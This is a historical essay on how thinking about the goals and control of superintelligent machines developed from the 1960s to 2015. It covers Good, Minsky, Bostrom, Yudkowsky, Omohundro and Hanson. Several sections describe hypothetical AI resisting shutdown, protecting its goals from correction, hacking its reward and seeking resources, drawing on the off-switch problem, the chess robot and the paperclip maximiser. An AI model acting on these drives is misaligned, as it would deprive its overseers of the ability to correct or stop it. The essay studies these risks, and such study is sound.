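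Another explanation is that AI researchers were busy arguing about whether machines could think at all. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Minsky went through the familiar doubts about whether a computer could be creative, have common sense, or be conscious. He expected that within a generation researchers would be experimenting with programs that "write better programs to replace themselves". Good had taken that idea to imply an intelligence explosion, but Minsky used it to show that machines could create new things. He also wrote that a robot ought to know itself well enough to be sure of staying "interested" in a long task until it was finished. Two years later, in the afterword to *True Names*, he warned that such programs might put their own goals ahead of people's. He evidently could see the danger, but in 1982 he was writing to answer sceptics.

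The most famous sceptical argument was about understanding and had little to do with danger. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rule book so good that he can answer written questions in Chinese, and asked whether anything in the room understands the language. The answers are the same either way, so an order to launch missiles would be just as dangerous if nothing in the room understood it. The physicist Roger Penrose's argument that human insight goes beyond anything a computer can do is more relevant, because if he was right, people might never need to worry about ultraintelligent computers.

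These debates took up time. Vincent Conitzer, an AI professor, wrote in *Artificial intelligence: where's the philosophical scrutiny?* (2016) that an introductory AI course typically spends a little time on philosophy, such as Searle's Chinese room, before moving on to technical material. But debating whether machines can think need not prevent people from debating their goals. I. J. Good used his example of the homing missile to answer the objection that machines have no feelings in two sentences, then went on to discuss what the machines might do.

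A better-supported explanation is that science fiction gave the subject a bad name. Good complained twice in four pages that people rarely discussed such machines outside science fiction, and he expected some readers to find his remarks "fanciful". Burden and colleagues quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote a book about threats to civilisation yet placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or even beyond "the visionary fringe". Conitzer thought that AI's early failures had made researchers anxious to look rigorous. At a major AI conference in 2016, a panellist remarked that a talk by Bostrom had been blissfully free of data, and drew supportive laughter. Some researchers complained online that inviting Bostrom had given him undeserved credibility.

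Early warnings mostly appeared where there was little reputation to lose, or came from people with secure reputations, which is what one would expect if researchers were afraid of looking foolish. Good put his 1962 chapter in a collection of speculative essays. Minsky addressed sceptics in the magazine of the main American AI society, but put his warning in a science fiction book. Wiener did publish in *Science*, but he was 65 and had already founded a field.

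Lack of money helps explain why interest did not turn into sustained work. After the conference, Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of social implications. In 1974, 1975 and 1976 he tried to hold a second meeting, on the Greek island of Spetsai, but could not find enough funding or participants. The banker Lord Balfour, the only member of the original group from outside AI and computing, told him that the others had shown "rather little support" for continuing. Even with a grant, Michie might still have lacked colleagues to continue the work.

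### Why people who expected superhuman machines wrote about other things

These explanations work less well for the singularity writers. They had no doubt that machines could think, most of them expected superhuman machines within a few decades, and few of them depended on grants for AI research. Vinge wrote science fiction himself, so he is unlikely to have avoided the problem for fear of being associated with the genre.

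How early writers felt about being replaced by machines is a poor guide to how much they wrote about the machines' goals. Moravec, who most warmly welcomed the machines as successors, designed one of the most detailed systems of control before 2000. Joy dreaded them but wrote almost nothing about their goals.

Others thought the outcome was unknowable. Julius Lukasiewicz, whom lukeprog quotes, wrote in 1974 that a merely intelligent person probably could not predict the effects of an ultraintelligent machine, but that "the temptation to speculate seems irresistible". If this belief kept people from discussing the goals of superhuman minds, it should also have kept them from discussing anything else such minds might do. Vinge speculated about many other subjects, so the belief only partly explains his silence about goals.

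The belief that nobody could stop the machines explains the neglect even less. Someone who cannot prevent a powerful machine from arriving has more reason to care what it will do. Inevitability is a good reason not to write about bans, and Vinge, Moravec and Drexler all argued against bans for roughly that reason.

Only a few people clearly assumed that greater intelligence would bring better values. Yudkowsky did in the late 1990s, and Moravec leaned that way. Good, Wiener, Minsky and Vinge did not. But the weaker assumption that intelligent machines would help solve the problems they caused was much more common. Good hoped for a machine's advice on control and ethics, Solomonoff on policy, and Yudkowsky on what was worth doing at all. Powell quotes McCarthy's plan to tell the Serbelloni group that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better".

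This habit explains the early writing better than anything else on the list. Many of these authors saw that the machines' goals would matter a great deal but went no further, which is odd unless they expected to get the rest of the answer later. Postponing a problem until better tools exist is often sensible. A chemist in 1800 would have been right to leave the structure of proteins to people with better instruments. But a machine that gives advice, unlike an instrument, has goals of its own, which is also why Good's plan to ask a docile machine fails.

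The remaining explanation is that nobody had a precise model of an agent with an objective, so there was nothing definite to work on. Burden and colleagues support this explanation, describing 20th-century ideas as speculation without a formal framework. They say work became more rigorous after 2000, when people began to model AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value.

However, Good stated the model in 1965. He defined the "principle of rationality" as the recommendation to maximise expected utility. An agent that follows it compares its possible actions *a* by calculating

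EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

Here P(*s* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to outcome *s*, and U(*s*) is how much the agent values that outcome. The agent chooses the action with the highest total. Good introduced the principle when discussing perception, where a listener has to decide which word a speaker probably said. He noted that writers on AI sometimes overlooked how hard it is to estimate probabilities, and he had written a separate monograph on that problem. He did not say that U might be just as hard to write down, although a few pages earlier he had worried about whether the machine would be docile.

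AI researchers also gave their programs exact goals. Michie discussed an imaginary robot whose world contained some objects and only two places, "here" and "there". Its goal was to have at least one red thing "there", which a programmer could write in a line of logic. That line was a complete statement of the goal because the world contained nothing the robot could damage while pursuing it. In another system, a robot had to push a box into a certain room without ever letting a wedge and a box be in the same room. Its programmers could list every forbidden situation because they had chosen what the rooms contained.

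Michie knew the real world was different. He thought a trip to the tobacconist was much harder for a machine than flying to the Moon, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. This was a good argument about planning, but it applies equally to goals. Someone who sends a robot for tobacco also wants it to pay and to avoid knocking down a neighbour on the stairs, and could not list in advance everything else it should avoid.

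Researchers did have a model of an agent with an objective, but they treated the objective as something the user would supply and worked on the other unknown in the equation, the probabilities. That was reasonable as long as their programs operated in worlds small enough for one line of logic to describe everything that mattered. Wiener went further into the problem than Good did, even though Good had an equation and Wiener's argument about the war game used none.

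### Would earlier work have helped?

Neglecting alignment could have been a bad decision by the early writers even if a better one would have changed nothing. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work on a risk earlier because they don't know when they will have to face it. If it arrives soon, nobody will have time to do the work that was put off.

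Suppose that somebody in 1965 thought there was a 5% chance of superhuman machines by 1985. In that case, perhaps 20 people would have worked on safety by the time the machines arrived. If the machines came much later, perhaps 2,000 would have. Suppose also that an extra researcher is worth less the more there are already, in proportion to 1 divided by their number. The expected value of one more researcher is then

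Early arrival: 0.05 × 1/20 = 0.0025

Late arrival: 0.95 × 1/2,000 = 0.000475

Early arrival is 19 times less likely, but preparing for it is worth about five times as much. The figures are invented, but 5% is a low estimate of the probability that people like Simon would have given to early arrival, since he publicly predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. Given their own forecasts, at least a few of them should have been working on safety. The machines did not arrive by 1985, but this doesn't show that preparing for them would have been foolish.

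It is much less clear whether the work would have been useful by the time powerful machines arrived. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord called one difficulty "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades early would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. The early research might address the wrong problem, or later tools might make the same work easy.

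Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about the same difficulty. Some sparrows decide that an owl would help them build nests, and most of them fly off to look for an egg. The two or three who stay behind to work out how to tame an owl soon find this hard without one to practise on. Bostrom dedicated the book to the sparrow who had urged the others to think about taming first, but he did not claim that the work would go well.

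The researchers at Serbelloni were worse off than the sparrows because they did not know what kind of AI to expect. They worked mainly on programs that manipulated symbols according to written rules. As Powell points out, the field later largely abandoned that approach for neural networks, and many of the harms the group predicted came from methods it had not considered. Anyone can read the goal of Michie's imaginary robot, whereas a language model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, and its behaviour depends on a vast collection of numbers in which nobody has written a goal. A 1970s method for checking that a robot's goal was correctly stated would have helped little with such a system.

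The record of early technical work is not encouraging either. Yudkowsky declared *Creating Friendly AI* obsolete within a few years of publishing it. Good's plans to train a neural network by reward and to teach ethics from examples were closer to later systems than most AI research of his time, but he had no network large enough to test them on.

Some useful ideas, however, could be developed without a machine to study. Burden and colleagues describe a problem that Soares and colleagues found with off switches. Suppose a machine expects 10 units of utility from continuing its task, and its designers must decide how much utility it gets from being switched off. If they choose 5, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the switch, and if they choose 15, it has a reason to make them press it. If they make it indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown unless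 things go very well.

Anyone who understood expected utility could have worked this out in 1965. Good's 1970 story gave the machine no reason to avoid being switched off, and a few lines of arithmetic would have supplied one. The result applies only to machines that behave like maximisers of expected utility, and Burden and colleagues question whether advanced AI must behave that way. Even so, the result would have given researchers a definite problem to argue about.

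People and institutions keep their value better than specific methods, because they can change direction when the technology changes. Ord thought an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. If Good's proposed association had opened in 1975 and trained only two people a year, it would have produced 50 by 2000, when Yudkowsky was starting almost from nothing. It might equally have closed within a few years, since funders who had lost faith in AI were unlikely to pay for protection against its success. Early interest would not necessarily have made anyone safer either. Good wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine soon, and Yudkowsky's institute began as an attempt to build one.

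Teaching might have changed the field's habits with little effort. Michie planned an Edinburgh course on machine intelligence that included its social aspects. If students had studied Wiener's war game as routinely as they later studied Searle's Chinese room, more of them might have asked where a program's objective came from. But the only preliminary reading Michie recommended was a paper on forecasting AI and its effects, and he planned to concentrate on predicting the rate of progress, so his students might have learned only to ask when intelligent machines would arrive.

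In the 1970s, AI researchers were not close to discussing danger so much that it could hold back the science. Michie's two-year study would have cost £4,000, one part in 25,000 of the £100 million that Good thought people might spend on an ultraintelligent machine. Some people worry about too much early discussion of danger. Conitzer reports that at the 2016 conference, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked the audience to imagine that all discussion after the discovery of DNA's structure had been about how people could abuse it. That would be a reasonable complaint about a field that talked of nothing else.

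## What turned attention to machine goals between 2002 and 2014?

In the twelve years after *Creating Friendly AI*, a few writers argued successfully for making goals the central question about superintelligence. Several had debated Vinge's ideas in the 1990s. With each argument, they challenged an assumption that had let earlier authors ignore machine goals. By 2014 a philosopher's book on the problem was a bestseller, though many AI researchers still doubted that the problem was real.

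### A mistake with no second attempt

Nick Bostrom began with the size of the possible loss, defining an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition excludes a terrible war that humanity could recover from, but it might include a permanent world dictatorship that ended all progress.

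Bostrom listed about twenty such risks and roughly ranked those that could cause sudden extinction by how likely he thought they were. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The solution was meant to serve people, but the machine pursued it as its only goal.

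Bostrom mainly argued against relying on trial and error. People learned to handle car crashes, epidemics and chemical plant accidents by suffering them and then taking precautions, but nobody can learn from an existential disaster afterwards. Three years later, Kurzweil's confidence in the market depended on buyers surviving a bad product and returning it. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, a figure he called his subjective opinion and did not derive from anything. But he argued that even a 1% probability would deserve serious attention, given the stakes.

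Bostrom still wanted superintelligence early because it could help make nanotechnology safe, whereas if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both technologies. Suppose that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 30% chance. Humanity's chance of surviving is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% if nanotechnology comes first, and 70% if superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger. Bostrom wrote that getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. That is probably true of nanotechnology itself, but it leaves out what researchers could do with the extra years. If they halved the risk from superintelligence, the chance of surviving with nanotechnology first would rise to 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5%, and waiting would be better.

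### From park benches to paperclips

In 1998, Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that turned the universe into park benches, but could not see why anybody would build it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) replaced the benches with paperclips and explained that a well-meaning team of programmers might build such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine would convert the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and would resist any attempt to change its goal. This moves him from level 2 to level 3 on the scale. In Ough's retelling, somebody gives the machine the task of improving a paperclip factory's output, which makes the story much like Wiener's 1960 bottle factory example, whereas in Bostrom's original the goal comes from a programming error and not from a request.

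Bostrom used the paperclip example to argue against attributing human motives to machines, as Vinge had done in his argument about the locked house. He pointed out that people are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to rebel, or it could equally well care only about paperclips.

Bostrom also argued that a machine would keep whatever top goal it started with, because it would use that goal to judge any proposed change. He compared this to friendship, since someone who tries to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend. The same reasoning applies to the joy-maximising AI that Yudkowsky had imagined in 1999.

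This partly answers Yudkowsky's earlier worry that a machine would lose its goal when it redesigned itself. It shows only that the machine would not give up its goal deliberately, and the machine could still damage the goal by accident. The argument also covers only machines with a single, clearly identifiable top goal, which people may not have. Bostrom considered this a good reason to build superintelligences with such a goal. But the design he recommended would preserve a programmer's mistake just as well, which makes the first choice of goal almost irreversible.

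Like Good and McCarthy before him, Bostrom hoped the machine could help with the hard part. People could ask it to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time. Unlike most of his predecessors, he warned against complacency, because the machine would need a suitable top goal before anyone could rely on its help.

### What people would want if they knew more

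In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to turn that hope into a definition of the goal. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is in it. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the diamond was in box B.

He proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up longer together. It would act where these improved wishes agreed. Where they conflicted, a strong and settled wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it was to call a programmer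 or shut itself down.

The proposal was an alternative to lists of moral rules, such as Asimov's laws or Moravec's body of corporate law. Yudkowsky imagined human psychology as a sum of 245 separate values and supposed that the programmers had captured the first ten. Even if they got those ten exactly right, the machine would ignore the other 235. If the list included safety but not liberty, the machine would give up any amount of liberty for a tiny gain in safety, as the robots do in Williamson's 1947 story. He also thought that people who wrote such lists were picturing the machine as an attentive human student, who would already share most of the values the list left out.

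Minsky had objected in 1984 that people have conflicting wishes, so no description of their minds can reveal a single purpose. Yudkowsky replied that the machine should consult the wishes people have about their own wishes. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but would like to be a person without hatred, the machine should disregard his wish to kill. This works when Fred clearly wants to be rid of one of his conflicting wishes, but not when he is torn between two lives and would be content with himself in either.

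The definition has other gaps. Burden and colleagues ask how much agreement would be enough. Yudkowsky conceded that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final answers, and the programmers would choose which one to start from. His paper reaches level 4, but he described the step that turns a brain into a volition only as "something complicated". He also said that getting a machine to pursue any intended goal at all was harder than choosing the goal. For example, a machine that people rewarded by pressing a button might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward.

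### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky developed this harder problem in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press. The draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". The published chapter (Yudkowsky, 2008) distinguishes philosophical failure, in which the makers choose a bad goal, from technical failure, in which the machine runs exactly as programmed but does not do what its makers expected.

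Yudkowsky based his example of a technical failure on Bill Hibbard's proposal to build machines whose goal was human happiness, which they would recognise from faces, voices and body language. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky asked whether a neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as smiling. If it did, a powerful machine that used this network to define its goal might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

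In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. In a passage that Yudkowsky reproduced in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard also argued that a superintelligence would recognise faces better than any person and would not be fooled by tiny pictures.

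Hibbard was surely right that the machine would not mistake the molecular faces for happy people. It would also know that its makers would be appalled. But if its goal is to produce whatever the original network scores highly, that knowledge gives it no reason to stop. The engineers' photographs would have contained no molecular faces, because nobody could make any yet, so the training would not have determined how the network scored them. Hibbard could have required the machine to keep correcting its idea of happiness as it learned more, but he would then have had to say what counted as a correction, which is the problem that coherent extrapolated volition was meant to solve.

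The exchange undermined the common assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine will understand what people meant and therefore do it. It also moved the subject closer to ordinary engineering, since a researcher in 2008 could build a network that sorts photographs.

### A chess robot that protects itself

In 1960, Arthur Samuel said that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own. His checkers program could not stop him from switching it off. In *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained how a more capable machine might come to resist being switched off, even if nobody had given it a will. He also presented the argument in a ten-minute talk in March 2008 (transcript in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009).

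Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess and that can predict the effects of its actions, including those on itself.

1. If somebody switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to stay on.
2. A better algorithm would improve every future game, so it has a reason to rewrite its own program.
3. A future version that wanted something else would neglect chess, so it has a reason to protect its goal.
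4. More computers, energy and money would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire them.

He predicted that, without very careful design, the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The example would work with almost any other goal.

Omohundro also gave a reason to expect self-improving machines to become consistent maximisers of expected utility. Suppose a machine prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it will pay $100 for each move to a city it prefers, three moves return it to where it started, $300 poorer. Animals and companies suffer for such weaknesses only when a competitor finds them. Omohundro thought that a machine able to inspect itself would look for all of them in advance and fix any that did not take too many resources.

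A machine with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off and to escape, even if it does not fear death or love freedom. Good's 1970 story and Vinge's locked house lacked this motive.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that he had expected people to agree there was an issue and start designing safe systems, but some audience members stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

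Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) makes a calmer objection, arguing that a program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined. This describes an ordinary chess program well. It searches board positions, which don't include a person reaching for the plug, and with a million times the computing power it would search the same positions more deeply. Omohundro's conclusion therefore applies only to machines whose planning includes themselves and their surroundings. But many of the most useful systems would be of this kind, because a program that manages a laboratory or a company has to plan around its budget, its computers and its own breakdowns.

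The drives may also be weak. A robot that only has to win one game by five o'clock has little use for a power station. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro's later restatement, describes a chess robot that wants money for chess books and tutors. It could presumably earn the money. Whether it steals instead depends on the chance of getting caught and on whether it cares about its victims. Omohundro argued that it would not care unless somebody had made it care. He recommended building human values into such systems, but he did not explain how in the talk, which leaves him at level 3.

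### Any goal with any intelligence

David Chalmers's 2010 paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* brought the singularity to the attention of academic philosophers. He connected the question of machine goals with an old dispute about reason. David Hume thought that reason serves a being's desires but does not choose them, which would mean that a very intelligent machine might have any goal. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would recognise moral duties, so greater intelligence might bring better conduct. Chalmers left the dispute open and considered how to constrain the machines' values in case Hume was right. He also discussed running them inside a sealed virtual world, but noted that a perfect seal would be pointless because people could learn nothing from the experiment. Goertzel, the AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, thought that Chalmers's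 core arguments were familiar, but credited him with showing that the case for a singularity does not require a precise definition of "intelligence", as long as some of the important abilities the word covers can keep improving.

In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) took a position close to Hume's and defended two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for almost anything. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's later book, lists the intermediate goals as self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

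The first thesis contradicts Yudkowsky's 1998 belief that a growing mind would discover the right goals. It also contradicts Moravec's more relaxed hope for humanity's mechanical children. Brundage illustrates the thesis with an agent as intelligent as Einstein that wants to spend its life counting blades of grass, which would be bizarre in a person but involves no contradiction. Bostrom made the thesis easier to defend by using "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Even a critic who insisted that real intelligence includes moral wisdom would still have to worry about a machine that had all of the planning skill without the wisdom.

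The theses are more troubling together than separately. Orthogonality alone allows for superintelligences with silly but harmless aims. But instrumental convergence implies that a machine counting grass or proving theorems may compete with people for land, energy and computers, so a designer can't make a machine safe just by choosing a goal that sounds innocent. Grba (2025) objects in *Insidious Imaginaries* that software with a fixed goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. That is true, but in Bostrom's argument the machine would seek power as a means to its original goal.

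### Doubts about speed and likelihood

Robin Hanson accepted that machines would eventually surpass people, but he did not expect one of them to do so suddenly. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). As Brundage quotes him, Hanson thought of intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". On this view, a company that invents a better module for planning gains a modest advantage, but other companies soon buy or copy it, so no single project improves vastly faster than the rest of the world.

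If Hanson is right, one badly chosen goal is much less dangerous. A machine built only to make paperclips would face police forces, competitors and other machines of similar ability, and people would have time to correct the next model. But goals would still matter even with gradual change. If every company copied the same flawed training method, the whole economy could drift in a direction nobody wanted.

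In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the question of speed as a ratio:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improvement, and recalcitrance is how hard improvement is. The table shows how much the result depends on recalcitrance if the machine supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, and intelligence and recalcitrance both start at 1.

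| As intelligence grows, recalcitrance … | Intelligence after five years |
|---|---|
| falls in proportion to it | Infinite after one year |
| stays the same | 148 |
| rises in proportion to it | 6 |
| rises with its square | 3.3 |

Self-improvement produces an explosion in the first two cases and steady or slowing progress in the others. Nobody knew which case was realistic. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly affects how fast it improves. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might stop machines from improving further, which could also explain why whales, whose brains are larger than ours, are not superintelligent.

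The main American society for AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took up the question in 2009. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, assembled a panel of leading researchers, who met at Asilomar in California. Most were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, and the panel suggested telling the public that these outcomes were unlikely. It also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Donald Michie had proposed something similar after the Serbelloni conference of 1972, and like him, the panel concentrated more on checking what machines do than on choosing their goals. The panel's scepticism is good evidence of what senior researchers believed, but it does not rebut Omohundro's argument, which requires a capable planner but not a sudden explosion.

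Goertzel accepted that the arguments had some logical foundation, but he accused Bostrom and Yudkowsky of exaggerating them. He wrote that they had shown that terrible outcomes were possible, then informally discussed those outcomes as if they had shown them to be likely. The orthogonality thesis is open to this charge because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal can exist, not which ones people will build. Hardly any of all possible goals would leave room for human welfare, but designers don't choose among them at random. They train and test their machines and discard the ones that misbehave.

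Bostrom's best reply is his 2002 argument that even a 1% chance of losing everything deserves serious work. This is a strong argument for research, but it is no reason to be confident that disaster will follow. Goertzel also complained that the two men treated the faults of machines that maximise a reward as faults of AI in general. He preferred to think of intelligence as something that develops along with its surroundings and may outgrow its original aims. Such a machine might avoid the paperclip problem, but its makers would be even less able to predict its eventual goals.

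### Oxford and the Singularity Institute

Developing the arguments required people with time to work on them. In 2005 James Martin, an entrepreneur who wrote about the future of technology, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed and which had enough money to support a few people for three years. According to Ough, the institute at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, including an EU-funded project on improving cognition. It turned towards AI in the early 2010s, as machine learning began to advance quickly.

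The Singularity Institute also moved from trying to build advanced AI to concentrating on its dangers, though Burden and colleagues say it is unclear exactly when. Goertzel remembers that in the institute's first years, its supporters thought Yudkowsky might solve the problem of Friendly AI any day. Yudkowsky became more impressed by how hard the problem was and how easily people fool themselves, and he spent much of the decade writing about rationality. The 1999 plan had been to set off an intelligence explosion by 2010. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues instead describe the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion.

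From 2006 the institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where Kurzweil and other optimists shared a stage with people who were worried. But the summit also helped AI developers find funding. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, used the 2010 summit to approach the investor Peter Thiel, who went on to back their company. In a later online argument, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, one participant doubts that the institute's own plan to build an AI did much to speed up the race, but sees a strong case that its talks and introductions did.

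At the end of 2012 the institute sold the summit to Singularity University, a kind of business school for new technologies that Kurzweil had co-founded. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. It announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in January 2013, although Burden and colleagues date the change to 2012.

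The two groups also began to publish together. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote for a Cambridge handbook, starts with near-term problems and the moral status of machines and leaves superintelligence until last. Readers put off by *Creating Friendly AI* could approach the same subject more gradually.

### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* began as a chapter in a planned book on catastrophic risks. He first describes several routes to superintelligence, including copying human brains into computers and genetic enhancement, and concludes that AI is the most likely. He then argues that one project might get far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world, and that disaster is the default outcome. Finally, he examines possible safeguards and finds most of the obvious ones inadequate.

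Bostrom described three ways a powerful machine could fail disastrously, which John Danaher discussed in a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In "perverse instantiation", the machine achieves its stated goal in a way its makers would hate. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI that keeps people "safe and happy" by sealing them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. In "infrastructure profusion", the machine uses enormous resources on a modest goal. In "mind crime", it mistreats conscious minds that it simulates inside itself.

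Burden and colleagues retell the case of a machine with a modest goal, which is to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop. The machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. If it is 99.99% sure, another count might make it 99.999% sure, and its goal gives it no reason to forgo that tiny improvement, even if it requires another factory full of counting equipment. Limiting the number of paperclips does not limit how much effort the machine will put into checking its count.

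Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller, which The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* presents as surprising for such a dense book. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. Brundage thought it thoroughly refuted the view that people could go on ignoring the risks, and called it by far the best work on the subject. But he found it short of practical suggestions. For example, Bostrom wanted society to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but gave little help with deciding which were which. Newspaper critics often replied that existing AI was still very limited. Brundage pointed out that this missed the book's argument that highly intelligent systems might be decades away, but keeping them safe was a large enough challenge to justify serious research already.

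### Better arguments, or a better presentation?

One explanation for the shift is that good arguments changed people's minds. The best evidence is Yudkowsky's change of view, which is recorded in the Extropians' archive. Critics were finding flaws in his theory in 1999, and by 2001 he had abandoned his case against giving machines goals. The change brought him little respectability, and in 2004 he was still introducing his main proposal with a prediction that it would be out of date by late June. The development of Bostrom's views can also be traced. His early example was a machine making benches, which he thought nobody would order it to do, and his later example was a machine making paperclips, which somebody might cause by accident.

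Some historians and sociologists explain the shift differently. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, describes it as a change of strategy. She calls effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. In her view, transhumanists recast their programme as the prevention of existential risk while continuing to promote the same technologies. She calls this "inoculation", because admitting a product's dangers in advance protects it from later attacks. In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier is less accusatory and treats the prevention of catastrophe as one of several transhumanist visions of the future, alongside libertarian and liberal ones, each with its own political assumptions.

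Gleiberman cites a document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised his colleagues in 2002 that they would win more support if they dropped their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and committed themselves to making new technologies safe and available to everyone. As evidence of continuity, she cites Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003, in which he warns about superintelligence and then recommends getting it as soon as possible. She also notes that writers replaced "singularity" with less embarrassing terms. Bostrom said openly that he avoided the word because of its associations.

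But Hughes wrote a year after *Creating Friendly AI*, so his advice cannot have caused Yudkowsky's change of mind. In fundraising appeals from 2002, which Gleiberman quotes, the Singularity Institute still promised that superintelligence would solve cancer, hunger and poverty. If the institute had adopted the language of risk to attract donors, that language would probably have appeared there first. The Future of Humanity Institute likewise raised money for work on human enhancement before it turned to AI. The idea of inoculation is also hard to test, because a sincere warning and a tactical one may use the same words. Some transhumanists thought the change was real and disliked it. The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for IEET in 2015, called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treated risk as a threat instead of an opportunity.

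The recasting account better explains why outsiders began to listen. Wiener had described the basic danger in *Science* in 1960, and Omohundro's nephew understood the chess robot at nine, so the idea's difficulty cannot have been the main obstacle. Goertzel thought Yudkowsky had already published almost every important idea in *Superintelligence*, in a rougher form. He thought Bostrom added the detail and sobriety of a good analytic philosopher, and a manner suited to the "buttoned-down grown-up world". Bostrom's position at Oxford probably helped, as did rapid progress in machine learning after 2012, which made the subject seem less remote.

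Funding was more a result of Bostrom's book than a cause of it. Soon after publication, Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, of which $1.5 million was to go to a centre that Bostrom led. Bostrom had been writing about machine goals since 1998 with much less funding, so the donation cannot explain his interest in the subject, but it helps explain why many more people could afford to work on it from 2015.

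## How did alignment become part of mainstream AI research after 2014?

Musk's donation followed a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers from universities and companies to spend a few days with people who worried about superintelligence. It then published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz, whose 2009 panel of AI researchers had mostly been sceptical about an intelligence explosion.

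Researchers could sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter without believing in an intelligence explosion. It said that AI systems must do what people want them to, and an engineer who cared only about self-driving cars could agree with that. This made the subject respectable, but it also makes the signatures weak evidence of how many researchers feared superintelligence. Money made more difference than the letter. Donald Michie could not raise enough for a second meeting after the Serbelloni conference of 1972, whereas in July 2015 the institute gave about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk, to 37 research projects.

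### Who started calling it "alignment"?

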